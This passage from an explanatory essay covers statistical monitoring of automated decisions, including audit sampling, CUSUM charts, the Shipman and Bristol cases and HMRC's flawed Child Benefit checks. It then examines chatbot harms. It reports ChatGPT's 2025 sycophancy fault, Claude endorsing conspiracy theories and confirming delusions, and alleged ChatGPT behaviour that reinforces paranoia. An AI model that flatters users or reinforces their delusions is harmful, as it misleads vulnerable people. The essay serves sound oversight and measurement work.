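Other answers take months or years to arrive. A bank doesn't know whether it should have made a loan until the borrower has had time to repay it. *CGR-CUSUM* compares ways of monitoring hospitals that fit surgical implants. Methods that judged each operation by whether the implant failed within a year lagged a year behind methods that counted each failure as it happened. The faster methods also flagged very different hospitals than the slower ones did.

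Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a model could wrongly reject everyone from one region and still have an excellent repayment record.

The bank can estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid by lending to a few of them anyway. Suppose it would normally refuse 20,000 applicants a year, and it lends to 200 of them, chosen at random. If 170 repay, then about 85% of the 20,000 would probably have repaid, give or take five percentage points. The bank loses money on the other 30 loans. A hospital can't do the same thing by sending home a random selection of patients whom its software classifies as dangerously ill.

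When experiments like this are impossible, the usual substitute is a second opinion from an expert who doesn't know what the system decided. This measures how often the system agrees with the expert, who may also be wrong. Giving some of the cases to two experts separately at least shows how often they disagree with each other. If they disagree on 10% of cases, an apparent error rate of 8% is weak evidence that the system is making mistakes.

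Acting on a prediction can also destroy the evidence of whether it was right. If software warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, and doctors treat the patient successfully, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, reviewers redo a random selection of decisions and compare their answers with the system's. The selection has to come from all decisions, including those that favoured the person, because an audit of refusals alone can't find people the system wrongly accepted. Reviewers should decide each case before they see the system's answer, and they shouldn't work for the team that runs the system.

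The number of cases reviewers need to check depends on how rare a fault the deployer wants to find. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of decisions, the chance that *n* random cases all miss it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives about 3/*f*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, reviewers need about 300 cases for a fault that affects 1 decision in 100, and 3,000 for one that affects 1 in 1,000. For the disastrous error described earlier, which affected 1 decision in 20,000, they would need 60,000.

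By the same formula, reviewers who find no errors in 3,000 cases can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. An agency that makes 200,000 decisions a year could still be harming almost 200 people annually.

A single wrong decision among 3,000 cases also looks like a clerk's slip, so reviewers who find one may not recognise a systemic failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least three examples, they need to review about 6,300 cases. At half an hour each, that is roughly two years' work for one person, which a large agency can afford but a small charity can't.

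Audits are much better at finding common faults that affect one subgroup. In the running example, 5% of claimants are paid fortnightly, and the system gets 40% of their decisions wrong. A random audit of 1,000 decisions would include about 50 of these claimants and find errors in about 20 of their cases, with no errors anywhere else. Anyone who sorted the errors by pay frequency would see the pattern at once.

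If the subgroup had only 500 members instead of 10,000, the same audit would include two or three of them. An agency can solve this by sampling each subgroup separately. With 20 subgroups, it could review 100 cases from each, 2,000 in all, and weight the results by subgroup size to get the overall error rate. A hundred cases are enough to measure a 40% error rate to within about ten percentage points, so a subgroup with that rate would stand out, provided someone had thought to sample it separately.

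### Counting reversals

Most deployers already have some ground truth that they don't use. Whenever an appeal, an internal review or a later check overturns a decision, someone has looked at the case and found the decision wrong. A deployer can count these reversals by subgroup and by reason with very little work. The count should include cases the deployer gave up before a ruling. Australia's government withdrew Madeleine Masterton's debt before the court could rule on it, so a count of lost cases would have left it out.

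But people who appeal aren't typical. Like the Americans who appealed against their health insurers, they probably have stronger cases than people who don't, and they may also have better paperwork or more help.

Comparing subgroups is no easier. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims in the north and 10,000 in the south. In the north 100 people appeal and 60 win, while in the south 400 appeal and 120 win. The north looks twice as bad if we compare the share of appeals that succeed (60% against 30%), but the south looks twice as bad if we compare reversals per refusal (1.2% against 0.6%). The system might be worse in the south, or the south might have a good law centre that takes on doubtful cases. An audit of a few hundred refusals in each region would show which region has the higher error rate, so a difference in reversals is best used to decide where to audit.

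A low number of reversals is even less informative, because the people who hear the appeals may share the mistake. Before the courts gave up the all-or-nothing rule in the Dutch childcare benefit cases, a count of reversals would have made the tax authority seem nearly always right.

Reversals are most informative when the deployer eventually checks everyone it acted against, whether or not they object. Britain's tax authority did this in the Child Benefit case described below.

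### Cumulative sum charts

An audit measures the error rate at one time, but the software and the people it is used on both change. A deployer can keep auditing a few cases every week, though one week's results are too noisy to be much use alone. With 50 audited cases a week and a normal error rate of 5%, reviewers will find two or three errors in an average week. If the error rate doubles, they will find about five, but they would also find five or more in one week out of ten when nothing had changed.

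A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, solves this by adding up the evidence from one case to the next. To look for a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, the deployer starts a score at 0. Each wrong decision adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693, because a wrong decision is twice as likely at the higher rate. Each right decision subtracts 0.054, because ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. If the score falls below 0, the deployer resets it to 0. An alarm goes off when the score reaches 4.

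While the error rate stays at 5%, the average change per case is

0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.054 = −0.017,

so the score keeps drifting back to 0. If the rate rises to 10%, the average change becomes

0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = +0.021.

At that speed the score reaches 4 after roughly 190 audited cases, or about four weeks at 50 a week. (The true average is nearer 160, because the score can't go below 0 and so never has to climb back from there.)

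The arithmetic closely resembles the betting test for reports, except for the reset. Without it, years of good decisions would build up a large negative score, and a new fault would have to cancel all of it before anyone noticed. With the reset, however, a false alarm is certain eventually. A system whose error rate stays at 5% will set off this chart about once every 4,000 audited cases, or every year and a half. Raising the alarm level from 4 to 5 makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and adds about 50 cases to the wait to detect a real fault.

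Some cases are harder than others, and a month of hard cases shouldn't cause an alarm. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives a version of the score that allows for this. If *p* is the expected chance of an error in a particular case, and *R* is the increase in the odds of error that the deployer wants to detect, the score changes by

ln(*R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)) for a wrong decision, and ln(1 / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)) for a right one.

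A rise from 5% to 10% multiplies the odds by 2.11, and putting *p* = 0.05 and *R* = 2.11 into the formula gives the 0.693 and −0.054 used above. For a complicated claim with an expected error rate of 20%, a wrong decision adds only 0.547 and a right one subtracts 0.201. A hospital that uses software to predict patients' risk of death can use that prediction as *p*, and the chart will then raise an alarm if patients start dying more often than predicted.

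#### Shipman and Bristol

Most evidence about these charts comes from medicine, where two British scandals led statisticians to ask whether ordinary records could have given a warning. Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP) near Manchester, murdered more than 200 patients. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many children died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s.

After Shipman's conviction, researchers at Imperial College London drew CUSUM charts of patient deaths for 1,009 GPs. According to a document in the evidence of the later Thirlwall Inquiry into baby deaths at a hospital in Chester, 12 of the GPs crossed the alarm threshold between 1993 and 1999. Shipman was one of them, but his figures weren't the most extreme. The other 11 worked in areas with more care homes for the elderly than average.

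So the charts would have put Shipman on a list of 12, with 11 doctors who had done nothing wrong. That is still much better than a list of 1,009, provided that whoever gets it reads the patients' records before accusing anybody. The expected rate matters too, because a chart that allowed for care homes would probably have left many of the 11 off the list.

Charts are much worse at detecting doctors who kill fewer patients. *Routine mortality monitoring for detecting mass murder in UK general practice* (2008) modelled three years of monitoring. CUSUM charts were the most sensitive method, but they reliably caught more than half of murderous doctors only if the doctor killed ten patients a year, and false alarms exceeded 15%. The paper concluded that such monitoring is at best a backstop. The main problem is that too few of a single GP's patients die for a small excess to stand out. An agency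 that makes thousands of decisions a month has much more data, but it loses that advantage if it draws a separate chart for every local office.

Several groups of statisticians reanalysed the Bristol figures. Spiegelhalter (1999), in *An initial synthesis of statistical sources*, compared results at Bristol and other specialist centres from 1984 to 1995 for the public inquiry. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a method closely related to the CUSUM chart to Bristol and to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. *Shewharts Forgotten Lessons* (2018) used both scandals to argue for control charts, an older manufacturing tool that separates ordinary variation from variation with a special cause.

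The Imperial group also worked for the Bristol inquiry. In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the group reports that it confirmed serious concerns about the surgery and established that routine administrative data could help to identify poor care. Hospitals were therefore already collecting data that could have been used to detect the problem.

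All these analyses were done in hindsight. The statisticians knew which doctor or hospital they hoped to find and could choose the baseline and threshold accordingly. Charts in everyday use are better evidence. Since 2007, the Imperial system has charted deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures at every non-specialist acute hospital trust in England. Soon after it began, it was critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care.

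Two smaller studies also support the method. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* reran a similar test on 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts. The test raised six alerts, and the state's official reports had identified five hospital-years with too many deaths. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* charted how often newborns had low Apgar scores, a quick rating of a baby's condition at birth. The chart detected a real rise, to 27 cases in a year when about 17 would have been normal. The paper recommends checking the data first after every alarm, since a recording error can look just like a decline in care.

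### HMRC's Child Benefit checks

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but some don't tell HMRC they have left. In 2025 HMRC used travel records to look for them and suspended payments to thousands of families who had never moved. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reconstructs what happened in unusual detail. HMRC had data at several points that could have revealed the problem.

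#### The pilot

HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which matched them with information that airlines collect before a flight. The Home Office sent back the details of anyone who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. It warned that the data couldn't establish where someone lived. The records included people who booked a flight but never took it, and they left out anyone who came home by ferry or train.

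The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. After removing people who had died, no longer received the benefit or were otherwise out of scope, HMRC had 4,183 matches to investigate. Experienced staff compared these with payroll tax (PAYE) records and removed 527 people who evidently still worked in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

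HMRC eventually found 61% of the 3,656 families ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. It estimated that the full scheme would save £14 for every £1 it cost. But the other 1,411 families, or 39%, had temporarily lost payments they were entitled to. HMRC regarded this as a small administrative burden on a tiny share of claimants, and preferable to making all 6.9 million families reconfirm their eligibility.

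The pilot had already given a clear warning about families in Northern Ireland. Many people there fly from Dublin because it is cheaper, and nobody checks passports at the land border on the way home. According to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*, the pilot flagged 129 families there, of whom only 28 had left. At the error rate in the rest of the pilot, about 60 would have been wrongly flagged. The actual number was 101, a gap that chance would almost never produce. HMRC could have found this by sorting its own results by region.

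#### What changed before the rollout

At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff decided to drop the payroll check at the start of the process. The experienced staff they had planned to use weren't available in time, and the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Staff at the workshop also approved a letter with 73 questions instead of 14 for people who had travelled within the European Economic Area. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risks of either change.

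In a third change, the Home Office accidentally searched five years of travel records instead of one, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. HMRC had been monitoring the share of claimants who were flagged, which was about the same as in the pilot. Many deployers monitor their systems this way because that share is always available. But it doesn't measure whether the flags are correct, and it can stay stable even when very different people are being flagged.

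HMRC started in August, opening 200 to 400 enquiries in most weeks, and it suspended each family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. By mid-September it had opened about 2,000. It then sped up sharply and opened 23,794 in total.

The slow start gave HMRC a good opportunity for an audit. When HMRC finally applied a simplified payroll check to everyone, it cleared 22% of the cases. If the early cases were similar, an experienced official who checked 100 of them in early September would have found about 22 people with a current job in Britain. That would have taken a few days, and more than 20,000 of the families were still being paid at that point.

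#### How the fault came to light

HMRC mainly tracked how many claims were ineligible and how much money it had saved. It had no targets for claimants' experience, but it counted their phone calls. Calls equalled 4% of open enquiries in the week of 15 September and 13% two weeks later. HMRC had expected more calls as the scheme grew, and total complaints about Child Benefit didn't rise, presumably because 23,794 families are a very small share of 6.9 million.

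According to the National Audit Office, HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act. Even so, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. More than 10,000 of the suspensions came after 12 October.

Journalists made the pattern public later that month. *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025), published by the Belfast news site The Detail, described people in the city who had received almost identical letters. One had flown to Italy from Belfast and come back through Dublin. Another had gone to England by way of Dublin three years earlier, and HMRC wanted the boarding passes. The Detail could see what these people had in common, which none of them could tell from their own baffling letter.

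Within days, parents in England came forward with similar stories. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reported on a man who had flown both out of and into Heathrow, so the Irish border couldn't be the whole explanation. The Detail and the Guardian then investigated together. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* describes people they found who had never boarded the flight in question, including a parent whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. A woman who had no passport took HMRC's letter for a scam and ignored it until her payments stopped.

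It is hard to tell how much of HMRC's response was due to the journalists and how much to the phone calls, since both came in the same few weeks. The National Audit Office found that HMRC made its changes within two to four weeks of problems emerging. HMRC stopped opening enquiries, brought back a simpler payroll check, apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply, and let them confirm by phone that they lived in Britain. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments.

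This was far faster than in the Horizon or Robodebt cases. The fault was easier to recognise because the letters named a trip, and families knew whether they had come home. They also noticed quickly that the money had stopped.

#### How many suspensions were wrong

By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 8,829 of the 23,794 families as eligible and removed another 5,327 because of the payroll check. Together these two groups made up 59% of the families. HMRC had found another 38% ineligible, and the remaining 3% of cases were still open. In the pilot, 46% of families were eligible or removed by the payroll check.

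The missing payroll check therefore explains only part of the harm. If HMRC had kept it, 5,327 families might have been spared, but the 8,829 others would still have temporarily lost their payments. The check can't clear people who are self-employed or have no job.

The figures also changed a great deal while HMRC worked through the cases. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave MPs a monthly breakdown in September.

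| End of month | Cases closed | Share of closed cases found ineligible | Cases still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% | 20,800 |
| November 2025 | 11,800 | 8% | 12,000 |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 8% | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% | 5,700 |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% | 500 |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 39% | 100 |

Someone who looked only at closed cases in December would have concluded that 92% of the suspensions were wrong. Families who were at home had good reason to reply quickly, but people who had left often didn't reply at all, and HMRC closed their cases later. A CUSUM chart based on closed cases would have been badly misleading for the same reason. The deployer should follow a fixed group of cases, such as everyone flagged in one week, until nearly all have an answer.

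HMRC's record-keeping added to the confusion. In January, Marks told MPs that 71% of the families had had their payments restored, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported that by March he had revised this to around 60%. He also raised the number of families affected in Northern Ireland from 346 to about 800, and a deployer that can't count a subgroup correctly won't notice a problem within it.

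Even the final figures are only approximate. HMRC treated people who never replied as ineligible, but some of them may have been eligible and either ill or, like the woman with no passport, suspicious of the letter. In the pilot, about 14% of the people whom HMRC first judged ineligible later won on appeal. Confirming residence by telephone was also easier than sending documents, so some people who had left may have kept their benefit.

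#### HMRC's defence

HMRC uses that last point to explain why the rollout looked worse than the pilot. The National Audit Office agrees that the telephone process probably lowered the standard of proof, and HMRC adds that its later payroll check was less rigorous and tended to favour claimants. Both are reasonable explanations for some of the difference between the pilot's 46% and the rollout's 59%, but neither affects the pilot's figure.

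HMRC also says it didn't use automated decision-making, because staff opened each enquiry and decided on each suspension. This may matter legally, but it made little difference to the families. The travel data determined which families staff looked at, and staff no longer had the payroll records that would have shown them a mistake.

Its better argument is that the scheme partly worked. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, and about 9,300 families really were receiving money they weren't entitled to. The National Audit Office thinks HMRC should keep trying such methods, with better control of the risks. HMRC could have caught most of those 9,300 without suspending payments first. Since March 2026, it has given families a month to reply before suspending anything.

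#### Northern Ireland and the national average

The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted* reported that at least 742 of the 826 families flagged in Northern Ireland were eligible. (By September, Marks put the number at 744.) This barely showed in HMRC's national results. With Northern Ireland included, 14,156 of 23,794 families (59.5%) were wrongly flagged, compared with 13,414 of 22,968 (58.4%) without it. Northern Ireland's 90% error rate raised the national figure by only about one percentage point because it had just 3.5% of the cases. Even if all 826 families had been wrongly flagged, the national figure would have been below 60%.

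#### What 51 compensation payments mean

HMRC has cited the low number of complaints and the small amount of compensation as evidence about claimants' experience. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of £63 each. The Detail counted almost 14,000 families whose payments HMRC had wrongly suspended, so about one in 275 received compensation.

People had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, and many will have decided it wasn't worth the effort once their regular payments resumed. As with complaints, HMRC can't tell from the number of compensation payments how many people the scheme harmed unless it also knows what share of them claimed. Phone calls were a much better guide, since HMRC handled over 22,500 about the first rollout, nearly one for each family.

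#### The second attempt

When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it opened only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case. HMRC brought back the payroll check, added ferry and rail records, and telephoned claimants to ask whether they understood the letters. It excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. At first it also excluded those who had travelled to other countries, but it included them again in April after their results proved similar to everyone else's.

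By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries, closed about 650, and found almost half of those 650 families ineligible. Marks presents this as an improvement on 39%, and it may well be one. But more than 80% of the cases were still open, and in the first rollout the share found ineligible rose from 8% to 41% between December and February.

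## Finding harm in chatbot conversations

Conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude rarely contain a fact as definite as whether a family lived in Britain, which HMRC could eventually find out. Chatbots reply to whatever a person types, so there is usually no decision to appeal, no case number, and no single correct reply to compare against. The harm can also build up over weeks, through replies that could each seem kind on their own. For example, a chatbot might agree with a frightened user that the neighbours are watching them, help them make sense of a parked car a few days later, and then help them write an accusing letter.

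The person harmed may also be pleased with the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In some, users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, then acted on them, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most of these users went on believing the theory and expressed no regret. They never reached the stage that Felstiner and colleagues call naming, in which people recognise that they have been harmed.

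### Two failures in 2025

The ChatGPT update of April 2025, mentioned earlier, is the best-documented case of a chatbot fault that surfaced quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users posted examples online, and staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

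OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests mostly looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with other people's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results, and it now says that was the wrong decision.

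User ratings may even have helped cause the fault. The update's training included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem with ratings of Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions, and to conversations in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their own values, often by sending a message they then regretted. So ratings can reveal harm that users notice, but harm they don't notice may look like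 success.

Accounts of delusions gathered more slowly. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) say the earliest published story they know of appeared in Rolling Stone in May 2025. It described people who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. National newspapers published more cases that summer. Many had been going on for weeks, so the April update couldn't be the whole cause. OpenAI had listed emotional reliance as a concern in an August 2024 document about its GPT-4o model. In August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been tracking such use for about a year. That October, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania.

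#### Was the first failure just easier to share?

Dai and colleagues conjecture that OpenAI responded so differently because likes and reposts on Twitter gave a crude count, showing that many people had seen the flattery and agreed it was bad. The accounts of delusions, by contrast, appeared on Reddit and in magazines, where readers saw them as individual stories.

This is probably part of the explanation. But the delusion stories had reached national newspapers by June, four months before OpenAI's estimates. If difficulty in sharing had been the main obstacle, one would expect the response to have sped up more. The April fault was also far easier to fix, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, because OpenAI could restore the old version. It had a clear start date, so users could compare Friday's ChatGPT with Wednesday's. And it affected nearly everyone, whereas delusions affected a small minority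 who often didn't think they were deluded. Because the two failures differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

OpenAI's October post discusses delusional beliefs and how ChatGPT should respond to them, so Dai and colleagues put it too strongly when they wrote that OpenAI had published no post explicitly addressing the delusion cases and that there was no reason to expect one. However, OpenAI hasn't explained how it missed the delusions, though it did explain in detail how it had missed the April fault.

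### Grouping conversations by topic

A company that can't rely on complaints can search its chatbot's conversations. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to do this without having staff read them. As *Clio* (2024) and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describe it, a language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, much as it grouped doctors' comments about the AI scribe, and another model writes a description of each group. Finally, a model grades each description for privacy from 1 (contains details such as names) to 5 (contains only generalities). Staff can start from a broad category such as writing assistance and work down to narrower ones.

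Unlike the scribe comments, these conversations can come from anyone who uses the product, including people who would never complain. Clio can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. It has more trouble finding harm, because a group labelled "relationship advice" could contain both sensible and disastrous advice. Dai and colleagues similarly note that user reports draw attention to what people found problematic, which a collection of all chats does not do.

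The privacy protection also hides rare faults. Clio discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would appear about 15 times among 1.5 million, and Clio would discard a group that small. A company could search more conversations, or use a classifier to look for the specific harm.

### Classifiers for signs of harm

Sharma and colleagues combined the two approaches to study Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. One scale measured the risk of distorting a user's view of reality, where a severe rating meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. The researchers then used Clio's method to group descriptions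 of what happened in the conversations.

They found a severe risk of distorted reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. A single average would therefore depend heavily on what share of conversations were about software.

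The researchers checked the classifier against human ratings, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because random guesses would pass it 62.5% of the time if the human ratings were spread evenly. The first filter wrongly removed slightly more than 10% of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see a belief that grew over several conversations, or a user who regretted something a week later and never told Claude.

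Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend, using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risks rose, most sharply around June 2025. Changes in topic don't fully explain this, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. But the people who give ratings may have changed. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 500 complaints about simple mistakes and 20 conversations with moderate or severe risks. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the share with these risks rises from 2% to 3.3% without any new harm. The researchers mention this possibility and don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

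### From a tiny share to a million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of each of three kinds of distress. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that Altman had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies each share by that total to get the numbers of people below.

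| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

According to OpenAI, 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, which is more than half a million people. A reviewer who read the chats of 1,000 random users would still have an even chance of finding nobody with these signs. The share of messages with these signs is a seventh of the share of users, so a company can make the same problem look smaller by counting messages. Anthropic's figure of 0.076% is not comparable with OpenAI's because it is a share of conversations, not users.

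With harm this rare, small classifier errors have large effects. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. For every million users, it flags 630 correctly and 999 wrongly. A simple count of flags would put the share at 0.16%, more than twice the true 0.07%. A company that knows both error rates can correct for this with the same calculation that the benefits agency used to estimate harm from complaint rates. But if the classifier flagged 0.15% of other users and the company still assumed 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.13%, almost double the true share. OpenAI's post gives neither error rate. Even clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's replies were acceptable agreed with each other only 71%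 to 77% of the time.

The 560,000 also include people whom ChatGPT did not harm. Some people have psychosis whether or not they use a chatbot, and some of them will get a helpful reply. Estimating harm would require at least knowing how often ChatGPT replied badly. OpenAI estimated that an update to its newer model, GPT-5, had cut replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in difficult mental-health conversations. But it gave no starting rate for real traffic, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI did publish some absolute scores, including that 27% of replies met the guidelines before the update and 92% after, but these came from test conversations that it had chosen to be hard.

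### What outsiders found

People outside the company can read users' public posts. For the Reddit study, Dai and colleagues collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on r/ChatGPT, the site's main forum about the product, from December 2022 to November 2025. A program learned to describe each post using up to four of 128 recurring features, and a language model named the features and labelled the posts. The researchers then tracked each feature's share of posts over time.

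The share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began to climb around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

The researchers also replayed the posts in order, using a test that, like the betting test described earlier, stays valid however often someone checks it. It would have raised an alert about therapy posts on 29 October 2024, six months before the rollback, but it never raised one when it used the features learned from the forum's first 16 weeks. The October alert depended on features relearned in April 2024 and on researchers who already knew that therapy was worth watching. The test would also have raised an alert about gratitude towards ChatGPT at about the same time as the therapy alert, and it isn't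 clear that anyone would have thought the gratitude alert important.

The alert also picked up people using ChatGPT for therapy, not harm from that use. Therapy posts were more than eleven times as likely as the average post to tell a personal story about ChatGPT's positive impact. Newspapers were already discussing AI therapy that autumn, according to the researchers' timeline, which includes a Washington Post article from four days before the alert. The alert would have been a good reason to read more posts and ask OpenAI for data, but it wouldn't have shown that anyone was becoming delusional. Reddit's users are also younger, more educated and more often male and white than the general population.

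Complaints could even mislead about which model was safer. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5 in August 2025, 1,332 posts on the forum expressed hatred of a version, objected to losing GPT-4o, or mourned lost conversations. At least 406 of these, about 30%, involved emotional engagement, although OpenAI had found that only about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages did. Someone who counted complaints as harm would have concluded that the safest course was to bring back GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon did for paying users.

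Families often notice harm that the user can't see. In 2025, Etienne Brisson of Quebec founded the Human Line Project after someone close to him had a breakdown involving a chatbot. The support group collects accounts from users and their relatives. Groups like this can notice when strangers describe the same sequence of events, and any channel that aggregates individual reports about chatbots should accept relatives' accounts for the same reason. But like any complaint channel, a support group hears mostly about severe cases and can't tell how many others there are.

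### The state lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI and Sam Altman ignored internal and external warnings, concealed serious risks, and released a product that encourages self-harm and violence (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* reports that the state wants civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13, and that some of the private lawsuits against the company cite growing delusions.

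Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have shared with it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the states' wider argument that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused that trust, including by reinforcing their delusions. The states still have to prove these allegations.

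OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards with experts' help. It wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Levy reports that OpenAI also said teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That is reassuring about typical users, but the average would still be under 15 minutes if 1% of teenagers spent five hours a day on it and the rest spent 12 minutes.

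The eight suits came about 17 months after the Rolling Stone story, so the problem was already known. They may still help measure it, because a court can order a company to hand over records.

### Privacy, and who holds the data

People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families, and many wouldn't want a company to search those conversations for signs of mental illness. Automated summaries reduce the intrusion but don't remove it. *CLIOPATRA* describes ways to extract private information from the summaries that systems like Clio produce. A classifier also creates new information. If it records "possible psychosis" next to someone's name, a leak of that label could do more damage than a leak of the conversation.

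Deleting data also makes harm harder to study. Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend through rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. A company could keep weekly counts from its classifier and delete the conversations, but it couldn't later run a better classifier on the deleted ones. Slow harm is the hardest case because detecting it requires linking a person's conversations over several weeks. A company could do this for a small random sample of accounts, under a code instead of a name, and delete the link afterwards. Privacy is a good reason to limit what a company keeps and who sees it, but a weaker reason not to count harm at all, since the company's models already process every conversation to reply.

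A harder problem is that only the company can do the counting. It chooses what counts as distress, when to measure it and whether to publish. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, which is understandable while methods improve but makes it hard for outsiders to check for progress. Sharma and colleagues published their classifier's instructions so that other companies could run the same test. A regulator could require each large company to run it monthly on a random sample of conversations, with independent clinicians checking a few hundred by hand.

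Users can also donate their transcripts to researchers. Dai and colleagues cite two such studies from 2026, one of which also found that emotional use grew over time. Because donors consent, this method avoids much of the privacy objection, but someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a secret mission to them is unlikely to volunteer for a study of delusions.

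## Searching incident databases and official incident reports

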